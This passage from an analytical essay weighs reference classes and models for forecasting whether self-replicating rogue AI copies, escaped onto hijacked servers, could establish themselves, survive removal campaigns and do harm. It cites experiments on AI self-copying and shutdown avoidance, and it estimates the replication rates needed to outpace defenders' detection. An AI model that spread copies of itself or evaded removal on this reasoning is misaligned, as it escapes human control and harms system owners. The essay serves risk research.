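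These differences stem from an older argument about how far to trust base rates when something is new. The best-known case for trusting them comes from Kahneman and Lovallo's 1993 article. Kahneman had once worked with a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members estimated that the job would take 18 to 30 months, but it took eight years. After they made their estimates, Kahneman asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years.

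The story is persuasive because the expert had known these facts all along and had not used them in his own estimate. But the outside view was easy to apply in that case, because other curriculum teams were plainly the right reference class and there were enough of them to learn from. A forecaster thinking about rogue AI lacks both advantages.

People can choose the class that gives the answer they already believe. One person mentions computer worms, which defenders have mostly contained, and another replies with rats and rabbits, which remain uncontained in many places. Forecasters call this "reference class tennis". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, complained in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) that an appeal to the outside view can end a discussion that should continue. If each person treats their own class as final, neither has a reason to look at how rogue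 replicating AI would work.

Forecasters on either side can choose a reference class that favors their view. A skeptic can choose worms since 2009, an alarmed forecaster can choose worms from 1999 through 2004, and both can truthfully claim to be using history. Forecasters can partly prevent this by stating beforehand which features matter and then accepting whatever the matching class shows. Few do, perhaps because committing to a class before seeing its numbers is uncomfortable.

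Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a different objection in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). He argued that people had stretched the term far beyond its original meaning, using it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a known bias, or distrusting an idea because it sounds weird. Research on forecasting supports using reference classes in certain settings, but he thought people were wrongly treating it as support for these other methods too. He recommended dropping the term and naming the specific method.

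Somebody who says that rogue AI is unlikely "on the outside view" might mean that very few worms have done major damage since 2009, that most security experts they know are doubtful, or that the idea reminds them of science fiction. Others can check and dispute the count of worms. The weight of the experts' doubt depends on who they are and what they have looked at. The resemblance to science fiction is hardly evidence at all, because so many things that sounded like science fiction in 2020 are now ordinary products.

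Giving up on base rates altogether would leave forecasters with less to check their first guesses against. The researcher Ben Garfinkel, posting as bgarfinkel, wrote that people who study threats to humanity's survival tend to worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyze. He argued that when someone first hears of such a risk, a 10 percent chance that it ends terribly can seem reasonable. More analysis may then lower that figure, but if nobody can do the analysis, the figure doesn't change. Rogue replicating AI is very hard to analyze, so some of the concern about it may reflect an uncorrected first guess. A first guess that is too low can also go uncorrected for the same reason, so the difficulty of analyzing the risk isn't evidence that it is small.

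### What happened when the two sides talked

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that tested whether discussion could bring the two sides together. The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. The concerned participants were all experts on AI or related risks, and most of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting world events over months or a few years. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, was 20 percent among the concerned participants and 0.12 percent among the skeptics.

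This was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants discussed each other's arguments and looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. Neither group moved much toward the other. The researchers found little sign that misunderstanding or lack of effort caused the disagreement, since the participants could explain the opposing arguments. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of the disagreement.

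Disagreement about the longer term explained more. The skeptics generally expected very powerful AI to take longer and thought people would have time to respond. When the researchers asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or well-being, the gap nearly closed, with a median of 30 percent among the skeptics and 40 percent among the concerned group. The researchers also saw signs of a deeper difference in worldview. Many skeptics thought a forecast of extinction needed especially strong evidence because changes that large are rare, while many concerned participants thought building something more capable than humans was dangerous unless somebody could show otherwise.

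One of the leading cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Yet the researchers expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap. On that evidence, a result like Palisade's chain of copies across four countries will change few minds about catastrophe, although it might change estimates of an outbreak. The study also cannot show how common either view is, because it had only 22 participants and the researchers picked them because they disagreed.

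In 2025, a later study by the Institute checked short-term predictions that superforecasters and experts had made in a 2022 tournament. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but it happened in 2025. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on past rates of progress. However, people who had done better on the short-term questions did not give noticeably higher or lower estimates of the long-term risk, so we can't use their record to decide which side to believe.

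No published survey seems to have asked forecasters which reference class they use for replicating AI. The Institute's questions were about AI risk in general, and most people who write about rogue AI never explain why they chose their comparison. A survey could ask forecasters for their reference class and then their probability, then give them a different class and ask for the probability again. If their probability hardly changed, they were probably using the original comparison to illustrate what they already believed.

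## How much does the choice change the estimated risk?

Forecasters disagree even when they use the same reference class, so the effect of changing the class is easier to judge when compared with that disagreement. GovAI's study of computer worms measured this disagreement among participants who all forecast the same kind of event, a worm like WannaCry or NotPetya that destroys or locks data.

### A survey inside one class

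Halstead and Righetti ran a small pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 cybersecurity experts responded, followed by 13 superforecasters but only 4 experts in a second wave in December and January. With so few experts, one person's answer can shift their median considerably. The participants read a 16-page version of the report that left out the GovAI researchers' own estimates, and they did not discuss their answers with one another.

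The survey compared two scenarios for 2026. In the baseline, AI does not improve further. In the other, anybody can download an AI model that has no safeguards, and a study finds that it lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, write an elite exploit within three months.

To estimate the risk in each scenario, Halstead and Righetti divided attackers into five groups that match RAND's levels, from hobbyists to leading states. A group's capability *c* is the chance that its members could build such a worm within a year. Its willingness *w* is the chance that at least one member would release the worm if able to. The chance of an attack by group *i* is then *p*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ*w*ᵢ, and the chance of an attack by anyone is

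1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅).

Multiplying the chance of an attack by the average damage from one attack gives the expected damage. For example, if three groups each had a 10 percent chance of attacking and the other two had none, the chance of an attack would be about 27 percent. At $10 billion per attack, the expected damage would be about $2.7 billion. The model covers only the first major attack, because that attack might lead to better security or inspire imitators.

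The participants estimated capability and willingness, while Halstead and Righetti set the damage at $1 billion to $150 billion. The participants also estimated the overall risk directly, as a check on the model.

| Direct estimate for 2026 | Baseline | AI helps hackers write elite exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $10 billion worm, median expert | About 12% | 41% |
| Chance of a $10 billion worm, median superforecaster | About 5% | 15% |
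| Expected damage from all such worms, median expert | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms, median superforecaster | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Both groups thought the new ability would roughly triple the chance of a very damaging worm, and their estimates of expected damage rose two- to fivefold. Participants mostly expected the risk to be lower if the developer kept the weights private and added safeguards, or if it gave defenders a four-month head start, but disagreed about how much.

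Halstead and Righetti call the participants' baseline damage estimates of $10 billion and $15 billion a year implausible. Worms that destroy data have cost about $1 billion a year on average since 2009. When Halstead and Righetti instead calculated damage from the same people's estimates of the chance of a $10 billion worm, they got about $1 billion a year for the superforecasters and $2.4 billion for the experts. The estimates therefore differed by a factor of six to ten depending on which question the participants answered.

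Very unlikely disasters may account for much of that gap. The median participant in each group gave about a 0.1 percent chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026, which alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected damage. A 0.01 percent chance would add only a tenth as much, and few people can tell which of the two figures is right.

### Where the participants disagreed

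Estimates differed most on willingness, the chance that any team of ten experienced hackers would release a destructive worm if able to. Halstead and Righetti put it at 4 percent a year, the median expert at 60 percent, and the median superforecaster at 90 percent. Halstead and Righetti based their estimate on the period between 1998 and 2008, when some criminal groups could probably have launched such a worm but none did. The median superforecaster gave these teams a 25 percent chance of being able to write an elite exploit and a 50 percent chance of managing the rest of the work. With those figures, lowering willingness from 90 percent to 4 percent reduces the annual chance of an attack from 11 percent to 0.5 percent.

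With each group's median baseline estimates in the formula, the yearly chance that anyone carries out an attack is about 4 percent for Halstead and Righetti, 26 percent for the superforecasters and 38 percent for the experts. Multiplying medians is a rough method, and the experts' figure depends on four people. Still, the answers differ ninefold even though these forecasters shared a definition of a worm and much of the same background material. Halstead and Righetti's 4 percent is also well below the 13 percent they get by counting past attacks. One reason may be that the model depends on whether attackers can write an elite exploit, while the attackers of 2017 used a leaked one.

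The participants also estimated when AI would give hackers this ability. The GovAI report's summary gives a median of 2031 for the experts and 2029 for the superforecasters, but a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. Claude Mythos overtook these forecasts in April 2026. Halstead and Righetti do not count the threshold as met, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available, but they now consider both dates conservative. The history of worms could not have helped the participants estimate these dates, because it contains no information about how fast AI improves.

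The survey also excluded worms that rewrite themselves, such as the Toronto worm, which one researcher told Scientific American "can learn". A forecaster estimating the risk from such worms has to extend the reference class or choose another.

### One escape and four records

Suppose somebody installs an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters on 20 hijacked servers, tells the copies to keep spreading, and then loses the ability to stop them. A forecaster wants to know whether the copies will establish a population, how large it will get, how long it will last and how much harm it will do. The forecaster can use the four reference classes to help answer different questions.

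| Question | Malware | Pathogens | Invasive species | Criminal organizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of establishment | Under 10% (early PC viruses) | No base rate; depends on *R* | 10% (tens rule) to 49% (birds) | No base rate |
| Peak size | Just under a million machines for a typical major worm | Depends on *R* and the number of hosts | No base rate | About 550 to 1,100 copies, if income sets the limit |
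| Duration | Usually days, but years for Conficker | Months for SARS, centuries for smallpox | Indefinite unless people eradicate it | Often years |
| Harm | $1 billion to $10 billion for the two best-documented worms | No base rate in money | 7–34% of established plants do harm | Under $10 million a year in ransom for an average gang |

The malware figure for establishment comes from IBM's finding that fewer than one in ten known viruses had caused any incident. Those viruses spread on floppy disks, and nobody has counted the modern worms that failed to spread. The figure for peak size comes from GovAI's list of 17 major worms. The 16 with a known count infected between about 21,000 machines (Mimail, 2003) and 50 million (ILOVEYOU). These numbers would greatly overstate the number of AI copies, because most hijacked devices could not run a capable model alone.

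Pathogens provide no base rate, so the estimate has to come from theory. In the simple epidemic model, one case and all its descendants die out with probability 1/*R* if *R* is above 1. If the 20 copies spread independently, the chance that all their lines die out is (1/*R*)²⁰, which is about one in a million when *R* is 2 and 15 percent when *R* is 1.1. If *R* is 1 or less, the population always dies out eventually. The pathogen class can therefore support a forecast of near-certain success or certain failure, depending on the value of *R*, which nobody has measured.

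Both rates from ecology may be too high if the copies have to work together to spread. In the earlier example, the critical population was 463, so a group of 20 would almost certainly shrink.

Police and researchers usually learn of a criminal organization only after it has survived its first months, so we don't know the rate at which new ones fail. But their income suggests a limit on how large a rogue AI could grow. Victims paid ransomware gangs about $820 million in 2025, and about 85 gangs were active that autumn, an average of just under $10 million each. An AI that earned this much and spent it all on renting hardware could run roughly 550 to 1,100 copies of the 27-billion-parameter model for a year.

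On these records, the choice of class changes the estimated chance of establishment about fivefold, from under 10 percent to 49 percent. It changes the estimated harm much more. WannaCry did about a hundred times as much damage as an average gang collects in a year, and NotPetya did about a thousand times as much. Part of this gap comes from what people recorded, since the list of worms includes only very damaging ones, and the gang figures count only ransom payments, not victims' other losses. Even so, the gap is far larger than the differences within the GovAI survey.

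### A mixture with invented numbers

A forecaster who cannot decide on one class can give each a weight. Suppose the outcome is that some copies are still running five years after the escape, despite serious efforts to remove them. No class has a reliable rate for this outcome, so the numbers below are invented.

| Class | Weight | Chance of lasting survival | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 50% | 1% | 0.5 points |
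| Pathogens | 20% | 5% | 1 point |
| Invasive species | 20% | 10% | 2 points |
| Criminal organizations | 10% | 50% | 5 points |
| Total | 100% | | 8.5% |

Criminal organizations have the smallest weight but contribute more than half of the total. Moving ten points of weight from malware to criminal organizations raises the estimate from 8.5 to 13.4 percent. Doubling malware's chance of survival, from 1 to 2 percent, would raise it only to 9 percent. With these numbers, a forecaster would learn little from better statistics on worms. The forecaster would learn more by finding out whether a rogue AI could regroup as a gang does, and whether 50 percent is a fair estimate for gangs.

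Which reference class contributes most to the estimate depends on the outcome being forecast. If an outbreak that behaved like malware would cost $1 billion, as WannaCry did, and one that behaved like a gang would cost $10 million, then at the original weights malware contributes $500 million to the expected harm in the first year and criminal organizations contribute $1 million. The same weights can therefore make criminal organizations the main concern in a forecast of survival and malware the main concern in a forecast of damage.

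The weights should also change as evidence comes in. Three similar escapes that all ended with no copies left would be much more likely if AI behaved like malware than if it behaved like a criminal organization. By Bayes' rule, the weight on criminal organizations would fall from 10 to about 1.5 percent, and the estimate for the next escape would fall from 8.5 to 4.2 percent. After ten such failures, the estimate would be 2.7 percent.

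Tom Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* (2021) contains an example of how this can go badly wrong. In it, someone starts with a 20 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people) is impossible and puts the other 80 percent on Laplace's rule, a formula that gives the first attempt an even chance of success. Because the rule makes early success so likely, decades of failure count heavily against it. By 2020 this person would be 92 percent sure that such AI was impossible and would give it a 1.6 percent chance of arriving by 2036. Recent progress has made that conclusion look very poor. The evidence correctly counted against an overconfident rule, but it shifted the probability to the only alternative, impossibility, which was worse.

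Early escapes could mislead forecasters in the same way. If the first ten rogue AIs fail because their models are weak, the mixture will give more weight to malware while improving models are making criminal organizations a better comparison.

### Averaging over classes

In *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser recommends using several reference classes, weighting them by relevance, and then adjusting the result for anything specific the forecaster knows. For example, a forecaster who learned that all the escaped copies relied on one company's servers could cut the 8.5 percent estimate sharply. Muehlhauser was responding partly to Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that people who rely on a single class claim to know too much. Averaging at least allows for the possibility that the other classes might be right.

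It also requires choosing how to average. The calculation above uses the plain average of the probabilities. A common alternative is to convert each probability into odds and take the geometric mean, which gives 3.5 percent instead of 8.5 percent for the same weights and chances. The result is lower because the geometric mean gives more influence to very low estimates. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a simpler example, in which one expert says 1 percent and another says 10 percent. The plain average is 5.5 percent, while the geometric method gives about 3.2 percent, which the post calls a bad answer.

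The right method depends on what the weights mean. If exactly one class describes how rogue AI behaves, and each weight is the probability that a given class is the right one, the rules of probability require a plain weighted average. Combining several people's views is different, because each person may have evidence the others lack. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50 percent, and separate pieces of evidence raise each of them to 80 percent. Their average is 80 percent, but someone who had seen both pieces would be at 94 percent. *Support for Geometric Pooling* cites a proof that, when people start from the same prior, a plain weighted average cannot match Bayesian updating except in trivial cases.

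A more basic objection is that probably no single class is right. A comment on Muehlhauser's post cites a 2011 study by Monteith and colleagues, which found that standard Bayesian averaging does poorly in practice because it assumes that only one of the models is correct. A rogue AI might get into computers like a worm and regroup after a setback like a gang. It could then be harder to remove than either, but an average of the estimates from each class can't exceed the highest estimate.

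The classes overlap, so averaging can also count the same facts more than once. For example, criminals wrote Conficker, and the theory of how computer viruses spread came from epidemiology. The number of classes is also arbitrary, and splitting one changes the average without adding any information about AI. With equal weights, the four invented chances average 16.5 percent. If the forecaster splits criminal organizations into ransomware gangs and terrorist groups, each with a 50 percent chance of survival, and weights all five classes equally, the average rises to 23.2 percent. Splitting malware instead into worms and botnets, each at 1 percent, lowers it to 13.4 percent.

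David Manheim argues in *Multitudinous outside views* (2020) that the choice of reference classes always depends on a theory of how the world works. A commenter proposed weighting the classes carefully but noted that the set of possible classes has no clear boundary, so nobody can weight them all. Another reply argued that weights are better than nothing but not the right answer, and that a useful model has to come first.

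Multicalibration partly solves the reference class problem when there is plenty of data. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* describes this method, which requires a model's predictions to match actual outcomes on average in many overlapping groups at once. A model of house extensions would have to be right on average for a given builder, for clay soil and for that builder on clay soil. The method can't be applied to escaped AI because it needs many known outcomes, and there are none.

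A forecaster can also report a range, here 1 to 50 percent, instead of a single number. *Opinion Pooling* includes such imprecise probabilities among the ways to combine opinions. The range shows how much the estimates differ between classes, but a security team would probably prepare very differently for a 1 percent chance than for a 50 percent chance.

### A different class for each stage

A forecaster can use each class only for the stage it fits best, instead of averaging across classes, because the causes at work change as an outbreak develops. Getting beyond the first servers resembles the spread of malware, sustaining a population resembles a biological invasion, and surviving a removal campaign resembles the survival of criminal and terrorist groups.

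Based on the record of PC viruses, a forecaster might give the 20 copies a 10 percent chance of spreading at all. Their chance of then becoming established could be 10 percent, based on the tens rule, or 49 percent, based on birds. Their chance of surviving removal might be 83 percent, the share of terrorist groups that policing did not end. Multiplying the three chances gives 0.8 percent with the tens rule and 4.1 percent with birds.

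These figures look better founded than the invented ones because each comes from real cases, but multiplying them counts some failures twice, which makes the estimated risk too low. The birds that failed to establish themselves include those that died soon after release. If the forecaster has already used the virus record to account for copies that never got going, applying the bird record subtracts similar failures again. The last figure may make the estimate too high, since RAND's researchers counted only groups active enough for somebody to record, and a population of copies that had barely established itself might be much easier to remove.

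The method also gives a forecaster more freedom to reach a preferred answer, because four classes and three stages allow 64 combinations. Halstead and Righetti warn against breaking a forecast into too many parts, because errors in different parts may be correlated and each part involves choices that readers will find hard to check. If all three stage estimates are double the true values, their product is eight times too high. Halstead and Righetti's model has only three kinds of input, and they note that simple models often forecast at least as well as complicated ones when data are scarce.

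### Modeling the mechanism

The remaining approach is to model how the copies spread and disappear, using past cases only to estimate the parts of the model. Some evidence suggests that this would address what people disagree about. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzed thousands of pairs of conflicting views on existential risk from AI. Causal claims made up 40 percent of the roots of disagreement and forecasts another 26 percent, both well above what their frequency in the arguments would predict.

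If copies work alone, Crawley and Tanaka's model gives the size of the population after a time *t* as

*N*(*t*) = *N*(0) × *e*^((*κq* − *μ*)*t*/*τ*),

where *N*(0) is the number of copies at the start and *t*/*τ* is the number of attempts each has had time to make. Suppose the 20 copies gain 20 percent and lose 15 percent per attempt. After 100 attempts, there are about 3,000. If they gain 15 percent and lose 20 percent instead, the expected number is about 0.1, so the population has probably died out. An error of five percentage points in each of two inputs is enough to reverse the forecast, and present estimates of both are far less accurate than that.

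The equation also assumes that *q* stays the same as the population grows. If the copies were weaker than the agents that installed them, as in Palisade's experiments with Claude, *q* would fall after the first generation, and a forecast based on the original agents' success rate would be far too high.

False precision is therefore as much a danger here as in the other methods. A commenter on Manheim's post describes how forecasters of COVID-19 deaths moved from simple trends to epidemic models. They ran the models with a range of values for *R*, got a narrow range of results, and trusted that range because it seemed to account for the obvious uncertainty. Then schools reopened or treatments improved, which the models did not include. With AI, the equivalent surprise might be a better open-weight model or a new way to detect copies.

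Knowing the mechanism does not guarantee accurate estimates either. Muehlhauser cites the speed of computer chips, which rose for decades until the trend broke down in 2004 for physical reasons that engineers understood. A researcher who later examined the industry's forecasts for him reported that the industry had identified the main obstacles well in advance. Yet the same forecasts, from 2001 to 2005, contained targets for chip speed that proved far too high.

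Forecasters have long disagreed about how to handle a case this new. Yudkowsky recommends thinking through the causes but drawing only loose conclusions, and only where the arguments point strongly one way. The economist Robin Hanson objects that new theories are far too easy to invent, and prefers concepts that have already proved useful on familiar problems. Crawley and Tanaka's model partly meets Hanson's standard, since ecologists have used similar equations for decades, but nobody has tested it on AI agents whose population can grow.

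The approaches can also support each other, because a forecaster can use a model to decide which base rates to look up. Manheim gives the example of Tesla's share price. In 2020 it had just risen far above its usual range, so past prices were a poor guide. But a forecaster who models the price as a random walk only needs to know how much it tends to move, and there is plenty of data on that.

For a rogue AI, the model requires a loss rate, and a starting point is the median time companies take to detect an intruder, which is ten days. If defenders removed copies at that pace, they would remove about 7 percent a day, and the population would grow if each copy set up a new one more often than about once every two weeks. If the median were one day, each copy would have to set up a new one about every day and a half. Researchers could replace these guesses with a measurement by hiding copies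 on a monitored network and timing how long the security team takes to find them.
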